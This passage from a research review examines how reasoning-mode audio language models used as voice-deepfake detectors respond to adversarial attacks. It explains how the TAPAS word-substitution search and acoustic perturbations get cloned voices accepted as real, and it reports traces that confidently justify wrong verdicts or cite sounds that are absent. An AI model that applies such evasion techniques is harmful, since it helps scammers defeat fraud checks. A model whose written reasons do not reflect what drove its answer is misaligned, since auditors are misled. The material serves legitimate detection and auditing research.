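| Model | Clean errors, direct | Clean errors, reasoning | Added by attack, direct | Added by attack, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.9% | 2.9% | 35.7 points | 42.8 points |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 5.6% | 11.2% | 35.1 points | 34.9 points |
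| Gemma 3n | 0.2% | 22.7% | 30.4 points | 26.4 points |
| Granite Speech 3.3 | 0.1% | 17.9% | 34.3 points | 31.8 points |
| **Average** | **1.7%** | **13.7%** | **33.9 points** | **34.0 points** |

On this reading, the attacks caused the same average drop in performance in both modes. Reasoning mode was about 12 points worse after the attacks because it was already that much worse before them. Only Qwen2-Audio had a noticeably larger drop with reasoning.

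Audio Flamingo 3 doesn't fit this explanation. Reasoning raised its clean accuracy in the main test, yet the success rate of attacks on it rose by about 20 points. So there is some evidence that reasoning makes verdicts more fragile, but it is weaker than the rise in attack success in 13 of 15 combinations suggests.

On average, the reasoning detectors made more mistakes on acoustically attacked clips than the direct ones did, whichever definition the researchers used. Someone choosing between the modes can rely on this simpler result.

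### Linguistic attacks

The linguistic attack comes from an earlier study, *What You Read Isn't What You Hear* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Its program, TAPAS, starts with the transcript of a fake clip. It deletes each word in turn, synthesises the shortened sentence and runs the detector on it to find which words most affect the score for being real. It then tries substitutes for those words first, keeping the one that raises the score most. A substitute must be the same part of speech as the original, and the sentence must keep nearly the same meaning.

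The attack's success depends heavily on the search. When Nguyen, Shi and colleagues replaced one random word with a synonym, at most 5.7% of AASIST-2's verdicts changed. With the full search, the attack succeeded against the same detector 58% to 67% of the time on the four Kokoro voices. Conventional detectors are therefore vulnerable too, and any weakness in the reasoning detectors has to be compared with theirs.

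Every clip in this test is fake, so a successful attack always means a detector accepted a fake as real. This makes the results easier to interpret than those for acoustic attacks. It also means the two sets of rates aren't comparable, although *SARA* contrasts a 61.7% success rate for linguistic attacks with 47.4% for acoustic ones.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
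| Qwen2-Audio | 82.8% | 31.5% | −51.3 |
| Granite Speech 3.3 | 94.3% | 51.8% | −42.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | about 95% | about 90% | about −5 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31.1% | 52.6% | +21.5 |
| Gemma 3n | 54.9% | 82.8% | +27.9 |
| **Average** | **71.7%** | **61.7%** | **−10.0** |

Average attack success fell with reasoning, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.27). With one average per model, the p-value is about 0.6. The revision says at one point that the average is higher with reasoning, which its own results contradict. The average is of little use because it combines two large falls with two large rises.

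The clean accuracies help explain the split. The table below shows how often four of the models recognised each synthetic voice as fake before any words changed, first in direct mode and then in reasoning mode.

| Model | American female | American male | British female | British male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 44.9% → 98.3% | 98.9% → 98.9% | 39.2% → 98.4% | 86.8% → 98.8% |
| Granite Speech 3.3 | 0.5% → 97.4% | 12.7% → 40.5% | 55.7% → 98.4% | 74.3% → 98.2% |
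| Phi-4-multimodal | 88.3% → 72.8% | 98.1% → 95.5% | 100.0% → 99.4% | 99.9% → 99.5% |
| Gemma 3n | 3.1% → 54.4% | 93.1% → 86.0% | 94.7% → 75.8% | 99.4% → 89.4% |

In direct mode, Granite recognised the American female voice as fake only 0.5% of the time before the attack, so a scammer could use that voice with almost any script. The attack success rate for this voice is 100%, but there were very few correct detections to overturn. The same detector was 99.9% accurate on ASVspoof, whose fakes come from older synthesisers, so it had probably learned the quirks of those synthesisers rather than features common to fake speech.

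For Granite and Qwen2-Audio, then, reasoning mode mainly helped by detecting speech from an unfamiliar synthesiser, which is valuable but different from resisting an attack. On the American female voice, Qwen2-Audio caught at most about 1% of the attacked fakes in direct mode and more than 70% in reasoning mode, whichever denominator the researchers used.

Granite's improvement may also come from a tendency to label speech as fake. Its reasoning mode labeled about a third of real ASVspoof clips as fake. This test contained only fakes, so that tendency would raise Granite's score, and there was no real speech to check for it. Qwen2-Audio's reasoning mode showed no such tendency on ASVspoof, so its improvement is more convincing.

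### Separating the working detectors from the broken ones

One way to isolate resistance to the attack is to look only at cases where the direct detector worked well before the attack. In ten of the 20 combinations of five models and four voices, it recognised at least 85% of the unattacked fakes.

| Direct mode's accuracy on unattacked fakes | Combinations | Attack success, direct | Attack success, reasoning |
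|---|---|---|---|
| At least 85% | 10 | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| Below 85% | 10 | 97.2% | 63.7% |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points where direct mode worked, similar to the rise under acoustic attacks. But it cut the attack success rate by about a third where direct mode had already failed or performed poorly.

This is a recalculation from the published results, with a cut-off chosen after seeing them, so it can suggest an explanation but can't confirm one. The result doesn't seem to depend on the exact cut-off. For the four models other than Audio Flamingo 3, a stricter cut-off of 90% leaves seven combinations, in which the success rate rises from 32.4% to 57.0%.

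Regression to the mean is a more serious problem. Sorting by direct mode's performance puts its lucky results in one group and its unlucky ones in the other. Reasoning mode, which played no part in the sorting, will then tend to look worse in the first group and better in the second, even if it has no effect. The second group also started at 97.2%, so it had almost no room to get worse.

The mix of models also differs between the groups. Phi-4 and Gemma account for seven of the ten combinations where direct mode worked, while all four Granite combinations are in the other group. The pattern could therefore come from the models themselves and have little to do with whether direct mode worked. Qwen2-Audio with the British male voice doesn't fit the pattern, because direct mode recognised 86.8% of the fakes and reasoning still cut the attack success rate from 81.8% to 19.5%.

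Qwen2-Audio's published results for the American male voice are identical with and without reasoning, at 98.9% clean accuracy and a 52.1% attack success rate. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

A better test would use a cut-off chosen in advance, new voices, one set of clips to sort the combinations, and another to measure attack success.

### The claim of a shield and a tax

In their first version, Nguyen and Le concluded more boldly that reasoning acts as a "shield" for some models and a "tax" on others. In the shield group, Qwen2-Audio and Granite, attack success fell significantly for the pair (p = 0.0027) but only marginally for each model alone. Phi-4 showed the tax, with a significant rise of 21.4 points. Gemma's average rise was even larger, but it was not significant because the results varied so much between voices.

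The explanation was that models that perceive the audio well can use reasoning to cross-check subtle anomalies, while reasoning leads the others to accept fakes.

These figures seem to come from the linguistic attacks alone. Phi-4's rise matches its linguistic result, and a paired t-test on the eight linguistic comparisons for Qwen2-Audio and Granite also gives p = 0.0027. Under acoustic attacks, both supposedly shielded models did worse with reasoning, by 9 and 15 points. The first version presented the shielding as a general property of the models, though it would still be useful if it worked against reworded sentences but not against acoustic attacks such as rain.

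The statistical evidence is weak even for linguistic attacks. Phi-4's rise is based on only four voices, and a paired test on them gives a p-value just under 0.05. Choosing the shield group after seeing which models improved also makes its p-value look stronger than it is.

The revision's abstract and list of main findings no longer mention a shield or a tax, and focus instead on how the two kinds of attack affect the reasoning traces and how those traces can be used to detect an attack. With the fifth model included, the comparison with and without reasoning now shows a consistent rise in attack success under acoustic attacks and no clear average effect under linguistic ones. This result is more cautious and fits the data better.

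### The source of the training traces

In an appendix to their first version, Nguyen and Le gave another possible explanation for the split. Qwen2-Audio had rewritten and filtered the traces, so they suited the way it processes sound. Phi-4 and Gemma had to learn a style of reasoning designed around a different model, and this alone might have made them worse.

The revision tested this by training on traces from a second source. Linguistic attacks on Phi-4, the clearest case of a reasoning tax, succeeded 52.6% of the time with the original traces and 11.7% of the time with the new ones. The rate in Phi-4's direct mode was 31.1%, so reasoning made the model more vulnerable when it was trained on the original traces and less vulnerable when it was trained on the new ones.

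*SARA* doesn't say what the researchers retrained for this comparison. Clean accuracy changed along with attack success, which wouldn't happen if they had only rerun the old detectors, so they must have trained new reasoning detectors. They report no new direct-mode results, and a direct detector has no traces to replace. Several training runs on each set of traces would show how much of the 41-point gap comes from the traces rather than from chance in training.

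The traces might matter so much because the published examples use the same observation to support opposite verdicts. In a trace for a fake clip, the speech is "perfectly fluent, which is a significant red flag". In a trace for a real clip, the speech is also fluent, with no hesitations or filler words, but this is "typical of a real person speaking in a calm and steady manner". The real clip also lacks signs of liveliness, which the trace describes as normal for a calm speaker. A model trained on such examples may learn to decide first and choose an interpretation to match, in which case the written reasons add little protection.

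A result for "Phi-4 with reasoning" therefore applies to one set of training traces. Anyone who fine-tunes a detector to reason should test the finished detector, and ideally train a second one on different traces before attributing the result to reasoning itself.

### How far the results extend

The revision also tested the detectors, without any attack, on three other datasets. Average accuracy was lower with reasoning on all of them.

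| Dataset | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021 | 95.5% | 87.8% |
| Fake or Real | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| In the Wild | 55.9% | 42.9% |

Gemma accounts for much of the difference. Its accuracy on ASVspoof 2021 fell from 98.0% to 64.2% with reasoning, while the other four models changed by about two points or less. Reasoning improved accuracy in three of the 15 comparisons, including Phi-4 on Fake or Real (from 51.2% to 60.2%).

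Many of these detectors did no better than chance on recordings from outside the ASVspoof family, with or without reasoning. Qwen2-Audio scored the same 37.2% on In the Wild in both modes, as would happen if both versions gave every clip the same label. Reasoning mode's success with the Kokoro voices therefore doesn't show that it generalises well to unfamiliar fakes.

Nobody attacked the detectors on these three datasets, so the evidence on attack success comes from ASVspoof clips and four voices from a single synthesiser. All of the speech is in English. The synonym search depends on how English words sound, so it could succeed more or less often in languages with other sound patterns or word forms. None of the attacks used noise optimised against each mode.

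The models have around 7 to 8 billion parameters and learned to reason by imitating traces. Nguyen and Le suggest that stronger reasoning in larger models might reduce the penalty, but they didn't test any. A large commercial model that developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning differs from these models in size, training and probably audio perception, so these success rates are a poor guide to how it would perform.

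## What the reasoning says when an attack succeeds

A detector in reasoning mode writes a couple of hundred words about a voice even when an attack has fooled it. This reasoning may support the wrong verdict, which makes the error more believable, or contradict it, which reveals the attack. Nguyen and Le measured how often each happens.

### Coherence and dissonance

Coherence is how often the stated reasons support the model's own verdict, whether that verdict is right or wrong. Dissonance covers only the wrong verdicts, and is how often the reasons contradict them. Let $E(r_i, c)$ be 1 if the reason about aspect *i* of the speech supports the verdict *c*, and 0 if it contradicts it. For a set of clips *D*, of which the model gets $D_{\text{wrong}}$ wrong:

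$$\text{coherence}_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} E(r_i, c) \qquad \text{dissonance}_i = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{D_{\text{wrong}}} \bigl(1 - E(r_i, c)\bigr)$$

To apply these formulas to thousands of traces, Nguyen and Le fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a text model, as a classifier. It labels the statement about each of the six aspects in a trace as evidence for "real" or "fake". A program then compares each label with the verdict. The classifier's F1 score was 95.19% on 100 traces that the researchers had labelled by hand. It has no label for neutral remarks, so it must label even "she speaks at a moderate pace" as evidence for "real" or "fake".

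Suppose a scammer adds traffic noise to a cloned voice, and the detector labels the clip real after writing this invented trace:

| Aspect | Reason in the trace | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Prosody | The pitch rises and falls naturally | Real |
| Disfluency | There isn't one "um", which is odd for a frightened caller | Fake |
| Speed | The pace is steady and conversational | Real |
| Speaking style | The accent stays the same throughout | Real |
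| Liveliness | There is no audible breath, even between long sentences | Fake |
| Quality | The traffic noise suggests a call from the street | Real |

Four of the six reasons support the verdict, so coherence is 67% and dissonance is 33%. If the detector had written the same reasons but labelled the clip fake, coherence would be 33%, and the clip would not count towards dissonance because the verdict would be right.

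The two measures overlap. Among wrong verdicts, coherence is simply 100% minus dissonance. If *w* is the share of verdicts that are wrong, then

$$\text{coherence} = (1 - w) \times \text{coherence when right} + w \times (1 - \text{dissonance})$$

Nguyen and Le don't report coherence for correct verdicts separately, but this formula recovers it from their other figures.

### Contradiction and justification

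Acoustic attacks lowered coherence in all five models, by an average of 14.2 points. Linguistic attacks lowered it by an average of only 3.9 points. In the first version of their paper, Nguyen and Le called the acoustic pattern a "panic" response and the linguistic one a "rationalization trap", in which the model confidently justifies its own error. The table averages their results over the three acoustic attacks and the four synthetic voices. The arrows run from clean to attacked clips.

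| Model | Coherence, acoustic (points) | Dissonance, acoustic | Coherence, linguistic (points) | Dissonance, linguistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −7.8 | 16.0% → 21.3% | +3.7 | 27.4% → 25.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | −8.2 | 46.0% → 29.2% | −7.3 | 2.8% → 9.6% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | −13.1 | 16.7% → 36.1% | −20.5 | 34.4% → 33.4% |
| Granite Speech 3.3 | −14.6 | 17.2% → 27.8% | −18.4 | 22.1% → 9.9% |
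| Gemma 3n | −27.4 | 83.4% → 67.9% | +22.9 | 12.6% → 11.2% |
| **Average** | **−14.2** | **35.9% → 36.5%** | **−3.9** | **19.9% → 18.0%** |

After acoustic attacks, 36.5% of the explanations contradicted the wrong verdict, compared with 18.0% after linguistic attacks. An error caused by a reworded script is therefore more likely to come with a convincing explanation. But the gap was almost as large for errors on clean clips, so it may come more from the clips, which are all fake in the linguistic test, than from the attacks.

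Nguyen and Le call dissonance a "silent alarm" that can appear in up to 78.2% of successful attacks. That figure comes from Gemma under the shape-and-space attack, but Gemma's dissonance was even higher on clean clips, at 85.8%. Dissonance also fell in Qwen2-Audio under acoustic attacks, which made its errors look better justified, although its clean figure of 46.0% covers only the roughly 3% of clean clips that it got wrong. Dissonance rose under acoustic attack in the other three models, most clearly in Phi-4.

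A model's reasoning can also contradict its answer when there is no attack. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding in more than 100 languages and dialects, describes cases in which a model reaches the right answer in its reasoning and then outputs a different one. A detector that flags contradictions will also flag these ordinary failures.

The average change in coherence under linguistic attack is small only because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Coherence fell by about 20 points in Phi-4 and Granite and rose by 23 in Gemma. The average absolute change was 14.6 points, as large as under acoustic attack.

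Granite's coherence and dissonance both fell under attack. On the American female voice, the attack success rate was 40.7%, coherence was 67.9% and dissonance was 8.2%. If the success rate is the share of wrong verdicts, coherence among correct verdicts was (67.9 − 0.407 × 91.8) / 0.593, or about 51%, down from about 85% before the attack. The rewording seems to have pushed Granite's reasons towards "real" whatever the verdict. The trace reads as a sound argument for the wrong answer when the verdict changed too, but about half of the reasons contradict the verdict when it stayed correct, so an auditor looking for contradictions would mostly find failed attacks.

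The most extreme case is Gemma on the American female voice, where the attack succeeded on every clip. Coherence was 95.3% and dissonance 4.7%, so a reader would find almost nothing wrong with the traces. The attack brought Gemma's verdicts into line with its reasons, which it seems to have changed very little. Before the attack, Gemma recognised 54.4% of these fakes, with coherence of 50.0% and dissonance of 4.3%. By the same formula, only about 12% of the reasons in traces that ended in "fake" supported that verdict, and roughly 92% of all its reasons already described the voice as real.

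The pattern partly held in the four detectors trained on the second set of traces. Acoustic attacks lowered coherence by 6 to 10 points in three of them, while linguistic attacks changed it by −3 to +7 points. In the fourth, the new Gemma detector, coherence rose by 27.9 points under acoustic attack, but this detector was only 52.9% accurate on clean audio.

### Detecting an attack from the trace

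Nguyen and Le also trained classifiers to tell attacked clips from clean ones, using the coherence of each aspect, the detector's confidence in its verdict and the detector's scores on a separate listening test. The best classifier, an ensemble of decision trees called LightGBM, reached an F1 score of 77.6%. Its F1 score was only 53.7% on traces from the second source when it wasn't retrained. Anyone who retrains a detector on new traces would therefore have to retrain the classifier as well.

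The classifiers did better on linguistic attacks than on acoustic ones (87.1% against 77.0%), even though average coherence barely changed under linguistic attack. One reason is probably the cancellation described above. A classifier can learn that contradictions suggest an attack on Granite and that unusual agreement suggests an attack on Gemma. Each model probably has one fixed set of listening-test scores. If so, the scores would help the classifier by identifying which model wrote the trace.

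The confidence score may matter more than the coherence measures. It had by far the largest coefficient in Nguyen and Le's regression for linguistic attacks, at 1.37, compared with −0.23 for the coherence of prosody, the strongest of the coherence measures. Every successful linguistic attack pushes the detector towards "real". If the score records how far the detector leans that way, the classifier could do well by flagging any clip with a high score, but on live calls the same rule would flag genuine callers.

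The F1 scores are also hard to judge because Nguyen and Le don't state what share of the inputs were attacks. Calling every input an attack gives an F1 score of 66.7% if half of them are, and 88.9% if four fifths are. Six kinds of classifier tried on linguistic attacks had nearly identical precision (the share of flagged clips that were attacks), between 81.6% and 83.3%, though the share of attacks they caught ranged from 67% to 93%. Random guessing would also have nearly the same precision however many attacks it caught, because its precision equals the share of inputs that are attacks. The classifiers therefore did much better than random guessing if half the inputs were attacks, but barely better if four fifths were.

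Even with an equal split, the overall classifier would wrongly flag about 24% of clean clips. If one call in a hundred is an attack, a bank would get about 30 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Whether the reasons are true of the audio

Coherence measures whether a model's reasoning agrees with its answer, without checking either against the audio. A detector that describes breathing that is not in the recording and then labels the voice real therefore gets a perfect score. Stated evidence that supports the answer but is not in the audio is called a hallucinated justification. *SonicBench* (2026) gives an example from ordinary audio, in which a model had to compare the reverberation of two recordings. The model chose the right recording in direct mode, but in reasoning mode it wrote a logical argument from acoustic details that contradicted the signal and chose the wrong one.

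The listening test suggests that such errors could be common in deepfake detection. Nguyen and Le asked their trained detectors questions with known answers about the six aspects, using 2,621 other clips. Accuracy ranged from 70% for Phi-4 on speed to 22% for Audio Flamingo 3 on disfluency, though a model can write fluently about hesitations even when it often misjudges them.

Wan, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this gap between fluency and accuracy directly in *SEAR*. They measured 35 acoustic features of ASVspoof clips, such as the share of silence and the spread of energy across frequencies, and worked out which values best separate fake speech from real. They then asked six models to label the clip, choose the feature that most strongly suggests a fake, choose the measured value of a given feature, and explain the verdict in their own words.

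The explanations scored 83% to 85% for similarity to the reference texts, but this kind of score is high for any two fluent texts on the same topic, so it means little by itself. The models chose the right feature only 12% to 24% of the time and the right value 10% to 26% of the time, when guessing would give about 25%. These measurement tasks are hard, since few human listeners could estimate a clip's spectral bandwidth. A model that fails them could still be right about something simpler, such as "no audible breathing", but its failure shows that a plausible explanation is no evidence that it can identify the acoustic signs of a fake.

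Other benchmarks check the content of explanations differently. *TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers fake images, video and audio, and reports that hallucination can severely disrupt the verdict. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) sorts the sounds named in a trace into categories such as matched, hallucinated and misused, and reports that accuracy on this measure falls as reasoning gets longer. Its reference descriptions come from another AI model, whose mistakes affect the scores.

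A detector can learn to write statements that are mostly true. Xiao and Dang (2026), in *VeriSpoof*, trained one to fill in fixed fields that a program can check against the waveform or the clip's labels. It stated the level of background noise correctly for 88% to 99% of recordings, and the loudness of the speech for at least 95%. However, the verdict depends on where the detector places the synthetic speech, not on noise or loudness, and on partly fake recordings the stated and labelled stretches overlapped by only 25% to 61%. An auditor who checked only the noise and loudness statements would miss these errors.

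An answer can also be correct without resting on the right sound. Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, introduced an audit called TRACE, which uses the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" and no written reasoning. They mixed known sounds and asked whether a particular one was present. They then removed each sound in turn and asked again. Let *m* be the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The audit calculates

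$$H = \min\bigl(m_{\text{full mix}},\; m_{\text{without another sound}}\bigr) - m_{\text{without the target}}$$

taking the lowest value if there are several other sounds. An answer fails if *H* is zero or less, because the model is then at least as confident that the sound is present in a mix without it as in some mix that contains it. In one mix of a creaking door and footsteps, Qwen3-Omni correctly reported the creak with a margin of 3.63. The margin was 2.87 without the creak and 0.88 without the footsteps.

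Across eight models and 3,456 mixes, 6.3% of 18,911 correct answers failed the check. The failure rate rose from 4.9% when the target sound was 5 decibels louder than the other sounds to 8.4% when it was 5 decibels quieter. In a simpler check that removed the target, the models still answered "yes" in 27.3% of the cases they had first got right. A written explanation of such an answer could name the correct sound even though the answer barely depended on it.

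### Whether the reasons caused the answer

A true reason may still have played no part in the verdict. Testing this requires changing the reasoning and observing whether the answer changes too. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, did so with Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on questions about animal sounds, languages, speakers' gender and emotion, and on two broader tests. They made four kinds of edit before asking for the final answer:

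- **Cutting the reasoning short.** If the answer stays the same, the model had probably settled on it before the missing steps.
- **Inserting mistakes.** If the answer survives them, it doesn't follow from the stated logic.
- **Replacing words with "lorem ipsum" filler.** If the answer survives, the extra computation may matter more than the content.
- **Paraphrasing.** If the answer changes, it may depend on the exact wording and not on the meaning.

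Paraphrasing the reasoning left nearly all answers unchanged, while the other three edits changed more answers as they altered more of the reasoning. For these two models, the meaning of the written steps seems to influence the answer.

The same models' reasoning depended much less on the sound. Mousavi and colleagues replaced recordings with silence, and another model rated how closely the new reasoning matched the old, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). Audio Flamingo 3 scored 3.65 on MMAU, not far below the 4.41 it scored with only a fifth of each clip silenced. It often described sounds that were no longer there. Qwen2.5-Omni more often wrote that it could detect no sound, and its score on animal sounds fell to 2.35. When the researchers added a voice repeating a wrong answer, the reasoning changed along with the answer. On animal sounds, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 3.04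 when the voice gave a wrong answer and 4.25 when it gave a correct one.

In other models, the reasoning may have no effect on the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* replaced models' reasoning with random words or invented sounds, and found that this made no difference to the answers of Qwen2-Audio and R1-AQA. This may not be true of Nguyen and Le's Qwen2-Audio detector, because fine-tuning can change how a model uses its reasoning.

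The two studies seem to disagree about Qwen2.5-Omni, which resisted misleading reasoning in *Beyond Accuracy* but followed inserted mistakes in the experiments by Mousavi and colleagues. The difference may come from how the reasoning was edited, since a model could ignore obvious nonsense and still follow a plausible error. *Beyond Accuracy* inserted crude claims, such as that a sound was like a bird and a tiger, while Mousavi and colleagues altered the model's own argument and let it continue from there.

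False evidence can also mislead deepfake detectors. Wan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni acoustic measurements along with each clip, then swapped the measurements between clips. This raised the model's equal error rate, the error rate when misses and false alarms are equally common, by 30 percentage points on one set of 200 clips and 18 on another.

Xiao and Dang trained their detector to base its verdict on the evidence it states. In a fifth of the training examples with reasoning, they reversed the statement about where the synthetic speech was and taught the detector to change its verdict to match. In tests with new wording, the verdict followed the reversed statement 99.5% of the time, compared with 73.8% without this training. The training makes the reasoning trace a more accurate account of the verdict, but it also means that an attack that makes the detector write "no synthetic speech"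 will almost always change the verdict.

### What an auditor can conclude from a convincing trace

Suppose the trace for a disputed call lists the speaker's breaths between sentences as a reason for "real" and contains no contradictions. The auditor can conclude that the text and the verdict agree, but learns almost nothing about whether somebody attacked the call, since Gemma's traces were most coherent when every verdict was wrong.

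The auditor can check the claim about breathing by listening or by measuring the waveform. To test whether the claim affected the verdict, the auditor needs access to the model. The auditor deletes or reverses the sentence, has the detector finish the trace, and repeats this often enough to rule out chance. Even if the claim is true and affected the verdict, it can be poor evidence, because a synthesiser can produce breaths. When Wan and colleagues supplied correct measurements, detection improved on one set of clips and got worse on the other, but neither change was statistically significant.

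Contradictions are more informative, but they aren't a reliable sign of a bad detector. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that, among image models trained to reason, those most robust to altered inputs also contradicted themselves most often, even on clean inputs. Choosing the detector with the fewest contradictions in its reasoning could therefore mean choosing one that is easier to fool.

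A contradiction between a model's reasoning and its verdict is a good reason to send the call to a human reviewer, but not to reverse the verdict automatically. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studied text models whose users kept challenging correct answers. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer on two sets of multiple-choice questions, its reasoning still reached the correct answer in about half of the cases, compared with 13% to 15% when its thinking mode was off. Yet replacing the model's answer with the one its reasoning had reached lowered accuracy on both sets, because the reasoning often contained the user's wrong suggestion as well as the correct answer.

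## Why putting sound into words may lose evidence

A detector that describes a voice before judging it may lose evidence it needs. People can hear qualities in a voice that they cannot name, and a description such as "steady pace, neutral accent" may leave those qualities out. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in people since 1990.

### Verbal overshadowing in people

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed US states and capitals. Those who described him were 25% worse at picking him out of a lineup.

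Later studies suggested that the effect was smaller, so many laboratories repeated the experiment using an agreed plan. According to the *Registered Replication Report* (2014), people who described the robber straight after the video were 4% less likely to pick him out than the control group. Those who described him 20 minutes later were 16% less likely. A language model writes its description immediately before its verdict. This is closer to the delayed version, in which the lineup came soon after the description.

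*Why do words hurt*, a review of explanations for the effect, cites experiments by Perfect, Hunt and Harris (2002) that also found it in memory for voices. The review also cites two failed replications with faces and a meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham (2001), which found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.12, accounting for between 1% and 2% of the variation in performance.

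Psychologists disagree about the cause. The words may interfere with the original memory, or describing a face may make people examine it feature by feature when they would recognise it better as a whole. People may also become more reluctant to pick anyone from a lineup. If every lineup in a study contains the culprit, researchers can't tell whether people missed the culprit because they remembered the face poorly or because they were more cautious.

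Some evidence suggests that a verbal description may make the original memory harder to use without erasing it. *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, by Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, describes an experiment from the 1990 study in which giving people less time to recognise the picture reduced the impairment, as expected if people retrieve the accurate visual memory first and the verbal one afterwards.

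### From people to models

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) used findings like these to predict where explicit reasoning would hurt AI models. It tested language models and image models on versions of six tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. Reasoning clearly reduced performance on three: learning hidden statistical patterns, recognising faces, and classifying items by a rule with exceptions. Its effects on the other three were mixed.

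The largest drop was 36.3 percentage points, but it came from comparing two different models, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The pattern across tasks is more useful, because it suggests that reasoning does the most harm when the evidence is hard to put into words, as could well be the case in deepfake detection.

One weakness of the analogy is that a witness at a lineup has only a memory of the robber, whereas an audio model still has the sound vectors in its context when it produces the verdict. It can attend to them as it generates each word. An effect like verbal overshadowing could occur in the model only if something stopped it from using evidence it still has.

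### Perception scores in the deepfake study

In the first version of their deepfake study, Nguyen and Le used verbal overshadowing to explain why reasoning made some detectors worse. They attributed Qwen2-Audio's resilience to how accurately it perceived audio, citing scores above 80% on their listening test. A model that perceives a voice accurately would presumably describe it accurately too, and so lose less evidence by relying on the description.

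The revised results don't support this. Nguyen and colleagues now report a mean of 49.4% for Qwen2-Audio, still the highest of the five models, but Phi-4 averages 49.2%. Reasoning made linguistic attacks far less successful against Qwen2-Audio and more successful against Phi-4, and a 0.2-point difference in hearing can hardly explain these opposite effects.

Across the five models, none of the six perception scores correlated significantly with the change in attack success between direct and reasoning mode. The strongest correlation under acoustic attack was −0.41, for speed (p = 0.13), and the strongest under linguistic attack was −0.40, for recording quality (p = 0.09). These correlations use 15 and 20 combinations of model and attack, but each perception score has only five values, one per model. With five models, a correlation would have to be almost 0.9 to be significant, so the study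 could easily have missed a real relationship.

One perception score correlated with performance on clean audio. Unexpectedly, models that were better at hearing hesitations did worse in reasoning mode (r = −0.945, p = 0.015). With six scores tested, there is roughly a 9% chance of at least one result that strong by luck alone, so the finding needs confirmation.

The researchers also ran the listening test on each model before and after reasoning training. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.67 points (p = 0.07). They take this to mean that explicit reasoning barely affects perception, but the comparison measures the effect of training. Verbal overshadowing concerns a different comparison, between how accurately a model hears a clip before and after writing 300 words about it.

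The average also hides differences between models. Ranking them by how much perception they lost gives almost the same order as ranking them by how much acoustic attacks gained from reasoning:

| Model | Perception lost in training (points) | Rise in acoustic attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Granite Speech 3.3 | 1.0 | 15.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.9 | 20.7 |
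| Gemma 3n | 4.7 | 18.5 |

This comparison isn't in the study, and with five models, a rank correlation this strong (0.8) would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Still, the comparison suggests an explanation other than verbal overshadowing. The training may have damaged the models' ability to perceive sound, whether or not they then described anything.

### Rival explanations

Suppose a cloned voice has a faint buzz between words, and the sound vectors contain that buzz. For several reasons, a reasoning detector could still classify the voice as real.

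It may lose the buzz when it turns the sound into words. The trace mentions a clear recording and a steady pace, and the verdict follows from the trace. Let *Y* be the truth (real or fake), *X* the sound, *R* the trace and *V* the verdict. If the sound affects the verdict only through the trace, then

$$I(Y;V) \le I(Y;R) \le I(Y;X)$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Evidence that the trace leaves out can't reappear in the verdict. The compression is severe. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite estimates of about 39 bits per second for the information in spoken language and 705,600 for CD-quality sound reaching one ear. A verdict of real or fake needs only one bit, though, so a short description is enough if it mentions the right detail. Direct mode can learn to use details that have no name.

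Alternatively, the detector's attention may move from the sound to its own text. Attention is the calculation that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The weights add up to 1, so sound and text compete for them. With $n_s$ sound vectors of average weight $w_s$ and $n_t$ text tokens of average weight $w_t$, the share that goes to the sound is

$$\frac{n_s w_s}{n_s w_s + n_t w_t}$$

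A detector might receive ten seconds of speech, encoded as 60 vectors, and a question of 40 tokens. If it weighted every vector and token equally, the sound would get 60% of its attention before it wrote anything. After a trace of 345 tokens, the average length for fake clips in the deepfake study, the sound's share would fall to 13%. Real models don't weight everything equally and can learn to favour the sound, but a longer trace adds more text that they would have to give little weight.

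A third possibility is that an early mistake leads to others. If the detector first writes that the pitch is natural, it becomes more likely to describe the speaker as relaxed, and then to treat the gaps between words as calm pauses. If an argument needs all *k* of its steps to be right, and each is right with probability *q*, the argument is right with probability $q^k$. At 95% per step, that is 74% for six steps and 36% for twenty.

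Describing several aspects of a voice separately could instead cancel errors. If five independent remarks are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. The deepfake detectors' six remarks are only partly independent, because each covers a different aspect but the detector writes it after reading the earlier ones.

Finally, fine-tuning may have changed the detector so that it no longer detects the buzz even when it answers without reasoning first. In that case, the trace is a result of the training and contributes little to the error.

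These explanations can combine, since a poor description does harm only if the detector then neglects the sound. They still predict different results when a tester intervenes:

| Explanation | What the tester does | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Words leave out the evidence | Adds the missing acoustic detail to the trace, then removes the sound | The verdict improves without the sound |
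| Attention moves to the text | Plays the clip again after the trace, leaving the text unchanged | The verdict improves |
| Early errors compound | Corrects only the first false statement and lets the detector continue | Later statements and the verdict improve |
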